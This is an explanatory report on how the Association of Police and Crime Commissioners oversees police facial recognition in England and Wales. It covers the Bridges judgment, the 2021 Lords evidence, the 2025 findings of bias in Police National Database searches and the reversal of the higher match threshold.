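# The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners on police facial recognition

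## What the association is and how police use facial recognition

The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) is the national membership body for police and crime commissioners (PCCs), the officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales. They set a force's priorities and budget and hold its head, the chief constable, to account. Facial recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Police use it to look for wanted people among passers-by and to identify unknown people in photographs and video. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) noted in a 2026 briefing that no statute deals specifically with police use of the technology. Forces rely instead on common-law powers and on general legislation about policing, data protection, equality and human rights. The Court of Appeal examined this arrangement in the Bridges case of 2020. Because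 so little law is written for facial recognition, control over its use depends heavily on local oversight, and therefore on what a commissioner can make a chief constable do.

### The commissioner's powers and their limits

Parliament created the office of police and crime commissioner in the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011. Commissioners replaced the older police authorities in November 2012 and serve four-year terms, according to *Role of police and crime commissioners*, a web page by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The government now plans to abolish them. Section 1 of the Act requires a commissioner to secure an efficient and effective force and to hold the chief constable to account for everything the force does, particularly for a list of matters including the chief constable's duties on equality and diversity. One of these is the public sector equality duty, which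 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as race and sex. Asking whether a face-matching system makes more mistakes with black people than with white people is therefore well within a commissioner's statutory role.

The Home Office set out the working relationship between the commissioner and the chief constable in *The Policing Protocol Order 2023* (2023). The commissioner writes the police and crime plan, which sets the force's objectives. The commissioner also receives all of the force's funding and decides its budget. Outside London, the commissioner appoints the chief constable and can remove them by following a statutory procedure.

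Section 2 of the *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* puts a force under the direction and control of its chief constable, and under the Protocol a commissioner must not "fetter the operational independence" of the force. The chief constable therefore decides whether to deploy officers and staff, including whether to send a camera van to a high street. A commissioner can ask beforehand why the force wants the van and can publicly criticise the results afterwards, but cannot cancel the deployment, move it or remove a name from the list of people the cameras are looking for.

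In practice, the line between operational independence and democratic accountability is less clear. In September 2024 the inspectorate found that legislation and guidance did not adequately define it, and that some chief constables and commissioners still misunderstood their roles, as Jacques (2024) reported in *Greater clarity on operational independence vital to maintain police impartiality*. The APCC's technology page also blurs the line a little by describing commissioners as having a "shared responsibility with chief constables for decisions to deploy new technologies". This seems to refer to decisions about whether a force should have the technology at all, since commissioners approve local spending. Under the Protocol, it can hardly include deciding where cameras go on a given day.

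Even the power over police budgets can fail to cover spending on facial recognition, as it did in London. London has no separate commissioner. The elected mayor does the job through the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, usually with a deputy mayor in charge of it, and oversees the Metropolitan Police (the Met), the country's heaviest user of live facial recognition. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, asked the mayor what it cost. According to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), the mayor replied that the Met had never submitted a business case, probably because the spending did not count as new investment and so did not need approval. The mayor also has less power over the head of the force than a commissioner has over a chief constable. The King appoints the Commissioner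 of Police of the Metropolis, London's equivalent of a chief constable, on the Home Secretary's recommendation.

### How the association speaks

The APCC began in 2012 as a transitional body funded by the Home Office. In March 2013 its members agreed to make it a permanent company and fund it themselves, according to the policing news service Police Oracle (2013). It has a board of directors and an elected chair. Emily Spurrell, the commissioner for Merseyside, became chair in September 2024 for a two-year term. The APCC's members include all police and crime commissioners, the mayors and deputy mayors who do the same work elsewhere, the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, and the City of London Police Authority.

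Most of the association's statements on a subject come from its portfolio leads, commissioners who each speak for it on one field. There are more than 20 portfolios, most with joint leads. The leads meet ministers and give evidence to inquiries, and the APCC answers national consultations on its members' behalf. Facial recognition falls under at least two portfolios. The APCC's *Developing the Workforce* lists Chris Nelson and John Tizard as the 2025 leads on performance, data and new technology ethics, and Darryl Preston and Andy Dunbobbin as the leads on forensics.

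The association runs its portfolios on a cross-party basis, as its technology ethics leads explained in a conference presentation, APCC (2026). An agreed position therefore has some support across parties, but it does not bind members. Each commissioner is a separate legal person under the 2011 Act and answers to a local electorate, so any member can ignore or contradict a national statement. Equally, one commissioner's remark about one force is not evidence of the association's view. According to the same presentation, commissioners have overseen police AI through regular meetings with the chief constable, ethics committees, and policy directions such as memoranda of understanding. All of these depend on the chief constable's cooperation or on publicity.

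### A live deployment, step by step

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of images of wanted or vulnerable people. In the Met, an officer of at least superintendent rank must first authorise the deployment as proportionate, although an inspector may do so in an urgent case. The most common ground for deployment is a crime "hotspot". The Met's policy, as quoted by Garbett, defines this as an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in it, is in the top quarter for the local command.

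Officers then assemble the watchlist, which the Met does no more than 24 hours ahead. It can include people wanted by the courts, sex offenders under supervision and people subject to court orders. It may also include missing people, according to the Home Office's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Police put up signs and point cameras at the pavement from a van or a lamppost. Garbett objects that the Met has placed cameras outside stations and shopping centres where anyone close enough to read the sign is already in view of the cameras.

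The software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the facial features. It compares this template with the template of every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. If no score clears the match threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. If one does, nearby officers receive an alert with the two images side by side. An officer looks at both and decides whether they show the same person and whether to approach. If the officer does approach, they have an ordinary police conversation with the person, which may end in an arrest. The force deletes the watchlist when the operation is over.

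The police choose the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Some forces use 0.6, according to POST. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, tested the algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police use. It found that, at the forces' settings, the algorithm had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. For someone not on the watchlist, the chance of a false alert was at most 1 in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 images.

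The length of the watchlist matters because the system compares every face with every image on it. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1 in 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 images would mean about one error in 60 million comparisons, and doubling the list would roughly double each passer-by's risk. Garbett found that nearly every watchlist the Met used was longer than the one before.

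Commissioners have no part in these steps. The Home Office guide includes commissioners and elected mayors in its outline of the legal framework, but in its worked example of a deployment, police officers carry out every step.

### Searches after the event and on officers' phones

Retrospective facial recognition starts with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's CCTV, a doorbell or a witness's phone. An investigator sends it to a trained operator, who uses software to compare it with the custody photographs on the Police National Database (PND), the intelligence system that UK forces share. The PND holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The software returns a list of the most similar images, and the operator decides whether any of them shows the person in the picture. An investigating officer then makes further checks before acting on a match.

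The people in that database do not know when a search is taking place, and police cannot notify them with street signs. They rely on the quality of the algorithm and the two human checks for protection. The National Physical Laboratory found that the PND algorithm returned the right person in 99% of searches where that person was in the database. It also found that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to return wrong images of people from certain demographic groups. The association responded to this finding with a public statement in 2025.

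In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and runs the picture through a phone app. South Wales and Gwent police use it. The Metropolitan Police was already running a six-month trial, limited to a small number of trained users, when POST published its 2026 briefing.

### What a false alert rate measures

The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives the fullest set of figures for live use. The accompanying press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025), reports more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. POST gives the total number of alerts as 2,077.

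The force advertised a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is 10 false alerts among three million faces, or about one in 300,000. Those 10 were also 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts, or about one in 208. Both rates are correct. The first is the risk that a person who walks past the camera triggers a false alert, and the second is the chance that an officer who has just received an alert is looking at the wrong person.

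British Transport Police, whose governing authority is an associate member of the APCC, tried live facial recognition at London railway stations in 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

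| | Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | British Transport Police, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3,000,000 | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face scanned | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 0.5% | 100% |
| Arrests | 962 | 0 |

A single alert is too few to judge a system by. Still, the per-face rate is the same in both columns, even though one operation found hundreds of wanted people and the other found none. The per-face rate looks small wherever the crowd is large. The per-alert rate depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist happen to pass. In London, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the deployment records behind the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The rail trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of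 £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the system, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

The Met's result is also far better than the laboratory's worst case. At that worst-case rate of 1 in 6,000, three million faces could have produced 500 false alerts. The figures do not conflict, because a worst case is an upper limit, but the gap is wide enough that a commissioner might reasonably ask what explains it.

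Of the Met's 2,067 correct alerts, 962 led to an arrest, partly because watchlists include people whom police want to check rather than detain. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions. In all of 2025, by Garbett's count, the Met stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action.

Eight of the 10 people whom the system wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The Met answered that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, and how to interpret them depends on how many of the people who walked past were black. This matters more if, as Garbett argues, the Met deploys disproportionately in areas with larger black and Asian populations. Officers stopped six of the 10 and arrested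 none.

### The scale of use

Every police force in England and Wales runs retrospective facial recognition searches, and together they made 252,798 in 2024. Live systems scanned 4.6 million faces across the two countries that year. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces using live facial recognition as of March 2026, and in June Statewatch's *England* (2026) listed 14 that had used it at some point.

The Home Office is paying for much of the growth. It provided 10 camera vans in August 2025 and announced 40 more in January 2026, enough for at least one per force. A commissioner who doubts the technology therefore cannot keep it out of their area by declining to buy a van, although the force still has to provide officers to staff the van.

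In London, the Met made three live deployments in 2020 and 231 in 2025, and it has begun to move from vans to fixed cameras. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, cameras on lampposts scanned more than 470,000 faces in 24 operations. The force says they led to 173 arrests and one false alert (Metropolitan Police, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, 2026). In June 2026 the Met announced dozens more cameras for central London by the end of the year (Foot, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, 2026). Oxford Street, one of the country's busiest shopping streets, was due to get its cameras in December (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026).

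## The Bridges case and the 2021 request for legislation

South Wales Police began trialling live facial recognition in 2017, with Home Office funding, and led the national testing. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. In October 2018 Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner living in Cardiff, asked the High Court to declare the force's use of the technology unlawful, with support from Liberty, a civil liberties membership organisation. It was the first case anywhere on the legality of police facial recognition. The local police and crime commissioner, Alun Michael, took part in the appeal and later answered questions about the technology in Parliament as a portfolio lead for the APCC.

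### The two deployments

Bridges complained about the trial as a whole and about two days in particular. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes both days. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. One watchlist held a single person suspected of a serious crime. Another held 382 people wanted on warrants, and a third held 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software reported ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within six to ten feet of the van and had seen no sign before then.

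On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to Cardiff's Motorpoint Arena, which was hosting a defence exhibition. Protesters at earlier exhibitions had caused criminal damage and made hoax bomb calls, and Bridges was at a protest outside. The watchlists covered 347 people wanted on warrants, 161 suspects, and a few people arrested at the event the year before. The system identified one person from the last group, a woman with a suspended sentence for a false bomb report. Officers told the event commander and took no further action.

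The system deletes the data of anyone it does not match, so the force could not check whether it had scanned Bridges on either day, but it accepted his account that it had.

### The High Court's ruling for the force

Two High Court judges rejected the whole claim on 4 September 2019. They agreed with Bridges that scanning a face interferes with the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, even if the system keeps the data only for a moment. Interference is lawful if it is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate. The judges held that the Data Protection Act 2018, the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies provided a sufficient legal framework. They also found both deployments proportionate, partly because the force had been open about them, and found no breach of the public sector equality duty.

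Michael welcomed the result and said his priority had been to ensure that the police "make best use of technology to keep the public safe" while obeying the law and protecting civil liberties (Thompson, 2019, *High Court 'recognises responsibility' shown by South Wales Police*). The chief constable, Matt Jukes, said it would be wrong in principle for the police to set the limits on their own use of new technology.

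### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bridges appealed on five grounds. On 11 August 2020 three judges unanimously allowed the appeal on grounds 1, 3 and 5 and dismissed grounds 2 and 4.

Ground 1 was about whether the force had acted in accordance with the law. Both sides now agreed that the police had the power to use the cameras, but human rights case law also requires that people be able to find the rules and foresee broadly how they will apply. The rules must not leave officials so much discretion that everything depends on what they want. The court also accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. It placed live facial recognition somewhere between keeping written notes on a man's attendance at public protests, which the Supreme Court had allowed under general law, and retaining DNA and fingerprints. The technology was new and automated, processed sensitive data, and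 scanned large numbers of people in whom the police had no interest.

The judges found that the framework fell short of that standard, with "fundamental deficiencies" over who could go on a watchlist and where the police could use the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed it to list suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court pointed out that the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later document left the category out, but this did not make the position any clearer. On location, the force said little more than that it had tried the system at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, which set no limit on future use. Its policies did not require reasonable grounds for thinking that someone on the watchlist would be at the location.

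The judges in Bridges did not require Parliament to pass a new Act, so later requests for legislation went further than the ruling. The judges held that a force's local policies could count as law for this purpose if the force published them, and they declined to decide whether the missing criteria belonged in local policies or a national code. They did think it prudent for forces' policies to be consistent, and suggested that the Home Secretary might amend the Surveillance Camera Code.

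Ground 3 followed from this. The force had written its data protection impact assessment assuming that it was not infringing Article 8, so the assessment failed to deal properly with the risks.

On ground 2, Bridges's lawyers argued that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everyone who walked past the cameras. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the effect on each person was negligible, and in its view a negligible effect does not carry more weight because other people experience it too. Ground 4 concerned a policy document required by the Data Protection Act 2018. The court saw no need to rule on it because both deployments took place before the Act came into force, and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had not yet issued guidance on what the document should contain.

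### The equality duty and the force's statistics

Ground 5, on the public sector equality duty, is the most relevant to the commissioner's role. Bridges complained that the force had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, but he did not allege that it was.

The force relied partly on figures from one of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts from deployments up to June 2018. Of these, 208 (72%) were false. Edgell found that 98.5% of the people in the false alerts were "white north European" and concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. The court explained that this did not follow, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing how many people of each group passed the camera, and the force did not know this because the system had deleted their data. If nearly everyone in the crowd was white, nearly everyone wrongly flagged could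 also be white, even if the software was much worse at recognising black faces.

The manufacturer had information that might have helped, but treated the details of its training data as commercially sensitive. It would say only that the data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not try to settle the technical dispute, but held that while commercial confidentiality might explain the manufacturer's refusal, it did not release the force from its own duty to make inquiries. The force also argued that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that in any case the duty is about what a public body considers when it makes policy.

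The court therefore declared that the force had breached Article 8, data protection law and the equality duty. It did not order the force to stop using the cameras, and the force did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020). In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), one of the Home Secretary's barristers called the outcome a narrow victory for Bridges, while Big Brother Watch called it historic and wanted a ban.

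### The commissioner's intervention

Michael's office was not a party to the appeal but had the court's permission to intervene, and it made submissions only in writing. Its barrister, Fiona Barton QC, took her instructions from the joint legal services of Gwent Police and South Wales Police, the force that Michael's office oversaw.

The judges recorded that they had received the submissions but did not describe the argument. The best evidence of which side Michael's office took is Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020), an article that Thomas Yarrow, the Home Secretary's junior barrister, wrote just after the hearing. It lists the commissioner among those who supported the force on ground 1. The force argued on that ground that existing law and policy were good enough, and the court disagreed.

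The legal submission is limited evidence, because it sets out what one office wanted a court to decide about one force, and Yarrow's summary covers only ground 1. Michael could also have thought the framework was lawful and still wanted to improve it. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the official who promoted compliance with the Code, had supported the force on the same ground, but when the judgment came out he said that he very much welcomed its findings.

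The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) also welcomed the judgment and called for a clear legal framework. No APCC statement on the ruling has been found, and Michael's office had made its submissions only on its own behalf.

### The 2021 hearing

The association's views are easier to find in evidence given 15 months later. On 23 November 2021, Michael and Darryl Preston, the commissioner for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, appeared before a House of Lords inquiry into the use of new technology in the justice system. The transcript, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021), lists both as the APCC's joint leads for data and bioethics. Michael was also the association's vice-chair. Their evidence is therefore a better guide to the association's thinking than anything Michael had said about the court case. However, both men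 often answered from experience of their own forces, and their spoken answers to unexpected questions cannot be treated as agreed policy.

David Tucker of the College of Policing, the professional body that writes national police guidance, told the committee that the College was about to publish guidance on live facial recognition because the court in Bridges had found an absence of policy. He said the guidance, which came out in 2022, would deal separately with the decision to buy the technology, the force's policy on using it, each deployment, and an officer's choice to stop someone. Lord Ricketts, a committee member, objected that the College seemed to act only after a court had found a weakness, by which time the police had already infringed people's rights. Tucker conceded that this was "a fair point" but said it was hard to write guidance for technology that was still developing.

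Baroness Primarolo asked who was accountable when such technology went wrong. Preston said a person whose rights the police had infringed could use the complaints system and ultimately go to court. Michael said the lines of accountability, from chief constable to commissioner, were "very clear". Primarolo doubted that 43 separate structures, one for each force, could protect people consistently. Michael answered that he would worry more about central direction, and that forces and commissioners worked together and challenged one another. She replied that collaboration was no substitute for clear accountability. He suggested that she was looking for a centrally controlled police force, and she said she was looking for principles.

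Michael and Primarolo were partly addressing different questions. Michael had explained who answers for a decision in each area, while Primarolo was asking what standard that person has to meet and whether it is the same in every area. The Court of Appeal had been closer to her position on this, since it saw value in consistent policies. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which brings together the heads of police forces, said the police lacked the resources to test new tools fully, so chief constables and commissioners were only "partially informed". Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, asked how 43 chief constables and their commissioners could understand the technology if no central body could vouch for it. Michael's answer was constant challenge and questioning, but this would not provide the missing test results.

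### Whether the courts ignored local scrutiny

Michael felt that the litigation had overlooked much of his office's work. He told the committee that he and the deputy chief constable had discussed at length which uses were acceptable and where to set thresholds, and that the force had invited the public to see the van at work. But he said "the courts were not interested in any of that" and had asked only whether it was legal.

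This is partly true, because judicial review assesses legality rather than a commissioner's performance. But the courts had considered some of these things. The High Court counted public engagement in the force's favour when it found the deployments proportionate, and the Court of Appeal upheld that finding. Ground 5 concerned whether the force had made proper inquiries about bias, and whatever questions Michael had asked, they had not led it to do so. Private discussions about acceptable use could not help the force under ground 1 because the public could not know what limits resulted from them. If those discussions had led to published criteria for watchlists and locations, the court could have treated the criteria as law.

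Michael also told the committee that choosing a watchlist "has to be a matter of judgment". The Court of Appeal had objected to officers exercising that judgment without criteria, not to the use of judgment itself.

### The request to legislate

At the end of the hearing the chair, Baroness Hamwee, quoted from written evidence that the APCC had submitted jointly with the NPCC and the Police Digital Service, a national police technology body. In the sentence she quoted, the three organisations asked the government to find out what the public would accept and to "legislate so that policing has a clearer basis" for its policies and decisions on deployment. She asked Michael to expand on it.

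Michael said that values and principles needed to be established in law. He wanted an approach based on values rather than rules, and thought that trying to prescribe everything in rules was likely to go wrong. Hamwee then asked whether more legislation was needed or whether the police should rely on existing legislation and on principles from case law. Michael replied, "I agree with that," without making clear which option he meant. He seems to have meant the second, because he went on to say that 25 years as a legislator had taught him that "laws rarely prevent what they forbid", and that well-intentioned legislation often got in the way.

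Michael had taken a similar position near the start of the session, when he said that what mattered was to set principles nationally, "whether it is in legislation or in guidance". He had also warned Primarolo against a rule-based approach. On his account, the request was only for a statement of national principles, which might not need a new Act.

Such principles would have done little to meet the court's objections in Bridges. The Data Protection Act already required the police to have a proper purpose and to use only necessary means, and the Court of Appeal had found this insufficient without criteria for who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used. Michael's approach could satisfy the court only if forces added those criteria in published policies, as the College's guidance was meant to help them do.

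Preston had been more supportive of legislation. He too wanted the government to set principles and leave operational decisions to chief constables, but his example was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which does more than state values. It requires the police to obtain authorisation for covert surveillance. Preston did not say that live facial recognition should have the same system, and he did not speak when Hamwee raised the written request.

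The written sentence is still the best evidence of the association's position in 2021, because the APCC put its name to it as an organisation. Michael weakened the request under questioning but did not withdraw it. Commissioners submitted the sentence jointly with police chiefs, so it is unclear how much of it came from each group. It also presents legislation as a way to help the police make decisions, which is consistent with either strict limits on the cameras or a law that simply confirms existing practice. Hamwee asked for specific examples of how principles should apply, but Michael gave none before the session closed.

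### The committee's report

The committee published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. According to Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse*, it described police use of new technology as "a new Wild West" lacking strategy, accountability and transparency. Michael's assurance that the lines of accountability were clear had evidently not persuaded the committee.

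The committee's position on legislation, though, ended up fairly close to the joint written evidence. Hamwee explained in a Lords debate that the committee wanted general principles in primary legislation and minimum standards in regulations (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022). The principles matched what Michael had said should be in law, but the minimum standards were closer to the rules he distrusted. The standards would have given all 43 forces the common baseline Primarolo had asked for.

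The government rejected the recommendations in summer 2022, saying there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances", Computer Weekly reported. The committee returned to the subject in January 2024, after hearing evidence from the police, who viewed the legal framework more favourably. In a letter quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK House of Lords Calls For Legislation on Facial Recognition Tech*, it said the findings in Bridges were specific to that case and could not be a clear basis for using live facial recognition. This time it asked for "a firm foundation in primary legislation".

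## The 2025 statement on biased searches and the association's claims about oversight

The association's sharpest criticism concerned searches of stored photographs, although most of the argument over legislation was about live cameras. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database (PND), and the association responded with a statement about bias, secrecy and weak safeguards. Three months later its technology ethics leads told a police conference how commissioners oversee such tools.

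### How the laboratory tested the search algorithm

The PND has had a face search since 2013, and it was last upgraded in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Cognitec supplies the software. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in winter 2023, when police had been using the upgraded version for about two years.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. The photographs included custody-style portraits, snapshots and selfies. The laboratory placed one portrait of each person in a database of nearly 180,000 real custody photographs from the Met, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people whose portrait it had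 left out. The second set gives the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a possible match.

With no match threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The laboratory therefore repeated the analysis at five thresholds.

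| Match threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, if in the database | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
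| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds about eight more people in every 1,000 searches for someone who is in the database, but it produces about 300 more wrong results in every 1,000 searches for someone who is not. Correct and wrong results both look like leads at first, so a force that judges the change by counting leads will think it is a large improvement.

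Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between the false match rates for black and white people from about 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio between the rates falls from more than 100 to about four, but the ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because it is based on roughly one false match for a white person. The gap is a better measure of how many more people a lower threshold exposes to suspicion.

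The rate also varied by age. At 0.80 it was 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger groups. At the highest threshold, 0.90, there were no false positives, but results still differed by ethnicity. The algorithm found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people.

A false positive harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the search picture, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person pictured. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if the search pictures matched the demographic make-up of recent arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they made up 9% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the results. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the people wrongly placed there.

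These rates do not apply directly to police work. The test pictures were mostly clear and well posed, while many that police use come from CCTV. The Home Office also counts about 19 million custody images in the PND, roughly 100 times as many as in the test database. A larger database creates more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

The Home Office did not publish the threshold that police use, but it gave a success rate of over 99% for that setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If police used a threshold in that range, the differences between groups were statistically significant.

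### The association's response

Wired-Gov, which republishes official announcements, carried the APCC's (2025) response on 5 December. Four portfolio leads signed it: Darryl Preston (forensics), Alison Lowe (race disparity, equality and human rights), and John Tizard and Chris Nelson (performance, data and technology ethics). Lowe is the deputy mayor for policing in West Yorkshire, and the other three are commissioners. Because the response was issued in the association's name and signed by the leads of three portfolios, it is much better evidence of a national position than Alun Michael's answers in 2021.

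The signatories first said that the test had revealed a "concerning in-built bias", which in some circumstances made the tool more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people. The figures support this. However, the statement does not mention sex or age, so it leaves out the group with the worst results. At 0.80, black women had a false positive rate about 25 times that of black men.

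The association then concluded that police had put the technology into use "without adequate safeguards". The laboratory's findings alone cannot establish this, because it tested the algorithm but not the officers who check its results. The Home Office said in its defence that these checks had always been in place. The history of testing gives the association a better argument. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. Police kept using the system throughout.

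The signatories accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". This is a little unfair to the human checks, which are deliberate and may have caught many errors. But the lack of evidence meant little at that point. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025, but that nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

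The complaint about secrecy is the best supported. The signatories said that people had known of the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or "leading sector stakeholders", which presumably includes the association. A Home Office minister later said that the laboratory had shared its first findings with the department in March 2024 (Jones, 2026, *Police*), that ministers had learned of the bias that October, and that the laboratory had delivered a final report in April 2025. Publication came almost eight months later.

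The association wanted independent assessment before police deploy such tools, continuing oversight afterwards, and accountability when things go wrong. It asked the government and the police to acknowledge their errors and to work with local and national governance bodies, saying policing could not be left to "mark its own homework". It did not ask forces to suspend the searches or to raise or publish the threshold, and it did not repeat the 2021 request for legislation.

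The statement's signatories said the laboratory's report concerned only the PND algorithm, not other facial recognition that police were using or testing. Live cameras in London and South Wales use a different algorithm, from the company NEC. The statement's general principles could apply to live systems too, but its finding of bias does not, and it would be wrong to cite the statement as opposition to live facial recognition.

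### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Days after the association's statement, Wilding and Boffey reported, citing internal NPCC documents, that police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024. The NPCC had ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

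At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents recorded a significant reduction in bias and "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". But the drop in possible matches does not show how many correct identifications police lost. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced the rate of correct matches by less than two percentage points. Poor CCTV images score lower even when the match is right, so the real loss could have been much larger. To judge whether the reversal was reasonable, police would have needed to count how many of the lost leads were correct, and the reported figures do not include that.

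In Bridges, South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by failing to find out whether its software was biased. In 2024, by contrast, the police did find out, briefly used a setting that reduced the bias, and then stopped using it. Because the duty does not dictate the result, the reversal was not automatically unlawful. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

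The episode also exposes a gap in the account Michael gave the Lords in 2021, in which the chief constable is accountable to the local commissioner. The Home Office buys the PND algorithm, and the NPCC ordered the change of threshold for all forces. A commissioner could have asked the local chief constable about it, but only after learning of it, and the signatories say nobody had told them.

### The regulator, the inspection and the replacement

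Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO, too, had learned of the bias only the week before. She found this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The ICO has legal powers over police data that commissioners lack, so low standing alone does not explain why the association was not told. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the office had audited the use of facial recognition at several forces, most recently Essex and Leicestershire, and found both good practice and areas for improvement.

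The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective facial recognition with help from the Forensic Science Regulator. The inspectorate's remit included checking whether the bias had affected anyone, and Jones added in March 2026 that inspectors would look for wrongful arrests.

The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a face match is intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that operators submitted blurred pictures and that forces kept custody images they should have deleted.

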